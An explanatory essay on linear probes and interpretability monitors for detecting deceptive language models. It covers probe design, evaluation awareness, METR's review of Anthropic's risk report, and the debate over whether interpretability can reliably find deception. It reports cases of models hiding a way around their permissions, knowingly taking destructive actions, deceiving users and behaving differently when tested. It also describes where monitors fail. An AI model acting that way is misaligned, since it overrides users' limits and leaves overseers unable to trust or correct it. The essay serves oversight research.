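Researchers disagree about whether one training set can be broad enough for detecting deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied linear probes trained with pairs of contrasting instructions. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. A single general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because they chose the probes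 after seeing the results. They recommend that organizations identify the threats they face and train a probe for each.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' results support a broader approach. Their data came from 28 sources, and performance on one set of agent tasks was still improving when they used all of it. Other models wrote nearly all the transcripts, and only 5.5% contained any reasoning, yet the probes worked on agents that reason. However, on the longer agent tasks, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid false alarms, so even this monitor depended on some knowledge of the threat. The agents were also following instructions when they deceived the user, and a model that sabotages its work without being told to might have different activations.

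### Leaving out the first token, or leaving it in

Many tools discard the first token because its activations are massive. This should do little harm to a probe on a text model with a BOS token, since the activation vector at that token is nearly the same in every text.

Including the first token can cause more trouble, because it can make an averaging probe's score depend on the length of the text even if the meaning doesn't change. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value at the first token is about 2,600. If the probe gives that channel a weight of only 0.01, the first token adds $26/n$ to the score of a text with $n$ tokens, which is 0.26 for 100 tokens and 0.0026 for 10,000. Kramár and colleagues' formula includes every token, but outsiders can't check whether Gemini has such massive activations. Either way, averaging over a long text dilutes the signal, which is enough to explain why their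 averaging probe failed.

Skipping other positions is riskier, because punctuation marks can attend to earlier text and some image models store a summary of the picture in background patches. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes read only the final question and answer, relying on the agent's attention heads to bring forward relevant information from earlier steps. This usually worked.

Omitted text can affect how well a probe works. In one test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a hint led models to abandon an answer they had given every time without it. The researchers normally removed the model's reasoning before running the probe, but keeping it improved every probe's AUROC on the two model families where they tried this. To check any other omission directly, one can train a second probe on the skipped tokens and see whether it detects the property.

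### What the unexplained part of an activation can do to a probe

A monitor built from sparse autoencoder features would miss any information in the large part of the activation that the features leave out. A probe that reads raw activations can use that information, so it relies on fewer assumptions in this respect.

Large unexplained activations can distort how a probe learns. Developers usually penalize the squares of a probe's weights to keep it from memorizing its training examples. Suppose one channel typically varies by 100 and another by 1. To have the same influence on the score, the second channel needs a weight 100 times as large, which makes its penalty 10,000 times as large. Training will therefore give the outlier channel more influence, even if the other channel is equally informative. Rescaling every channel to the same spread before training removes this bias.

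A probe also detects only what its labels mark. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are meant to detect false statements, and the researchers say they don't aim to detect statements that are misleading but true. Probes detect correlations and may not find the variables a model actually uses, which Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem. A monitor that relies on a correlation can work well, but only while the correlation holds.

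### Interpretability in pre-release assessments

Google used its findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues cite two Anthropic studies that also found probes a promising and inexpensive way to detect misuse. The error rates of these monitors are measurable because experts can label requests for cyberattacks. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. This falls well short of Amodei's hope, in a 2025 essay, that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks".

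Anthropic also uses interpretability to assess its models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs, autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, analyzes cases in which the model hid a way around its permissions.

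Some of these analyses address questions that a transcript can't settle. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic says its analyses indicate that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. This affects the remedy, because a model that doesn't recognize a boundary needs different training from one that knowingly crosses it.

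Error rates for such findings are much harder to estimate. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior. Nobody has ground truth for what a model privately recognized either, so the rise from 32% to 43% could partly reflect tools that read the newer model better.

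### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines such assessments with other evidence in an argument about the risk of catastrophe. It claims that severe misalignment that is present in most situations and unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, drawing on earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training process itself and the alignment assessment. None of them alone supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", so the combined conclusion is reasonable only if the arguments don't share a weakness. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes, which would weaken any argument that relies on how models behaved in tests.

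The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low rather than very low because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring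 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none. METR assessed Anthropic's whole argument and did not test any activation monitor. Its reasoning still matters for monitors, because a conclusion that rests on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. Monitoring would then have to provide more of the assurance, and METR doubts that it can do so yet.

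### Medical tests and new cases

One response is that people can use a monitor without understanding it. Doctors can use a blood test whose biochemistry nobody has worked out, provided they know how often it is wrong. Neel Nanda, whose team built Google's probes, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

The comparison works well for misuse because Google could measure its error rates on thousands of labeled prompts, as doctors measure a test's accuracy on patients with a confirmed diagnosis. It works less well for deception because researchers have few confirmed cases of an advanced model deceiving people on its own initiative, so they use instructed agents and model organisms instead. A medical test validated only on deliberately infected patients might still work on other people, but its measured error rates would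 be less convincing.

The opposing view is that a monitor deserves trust on new cases only if people understand why it works. People often argue that looking inside a model could provide highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, says he used to believe this but now thinks the argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than tests of behavior. Both methods have deep flaws, and finding no sign of deception doesn't prove that there is none. He asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure.

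A commenter on the essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out the 0.1% where deception might hide. Another commenter agreed in principle but said that no existing explanation covers more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addresses. A further objection was that a reconstruction could carry unwanted information in the exact values of its features, so people would count it as understood when it wasn't.

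Other replies questioned whether such complete knowledge is necessary. One commenter argued that it is enough to know whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling from one generation of models to the next. This standard is much easier for a monitor to meet, but it requires the monitor's errors to stay about the same across generations. The evaluation-awareness figures for the Claude models show how hard it is to be sure of that. A commenter with experience in neuroscience warned that easy access to a network's activity doesn't solve the field's fundamental problems, and worried that developers would make decisions believing that their tools catch everything.

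Nanda suggests combining interpretability with other imperfect methods that fail in different cases. If a probe and a language model that reads the transcript each miss 10% of bad actions, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. So developers should report how often their monitors fail together, as well as each monitor's error rate.

Understanding the mechanisms would help show whether a probe and a text monitor are likely to fail together. If both depend on the model's written reasoning, both may fail when the reasoning leaves something out, whereas a probe that reads a separate internal signal could still work. Hollinsworth and colleagues did a simple version of this check by comparing probes with the model's own answers. For hidden goals, they found that a probe with a high score may add little to what can be learned from the model's output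 probabilities.
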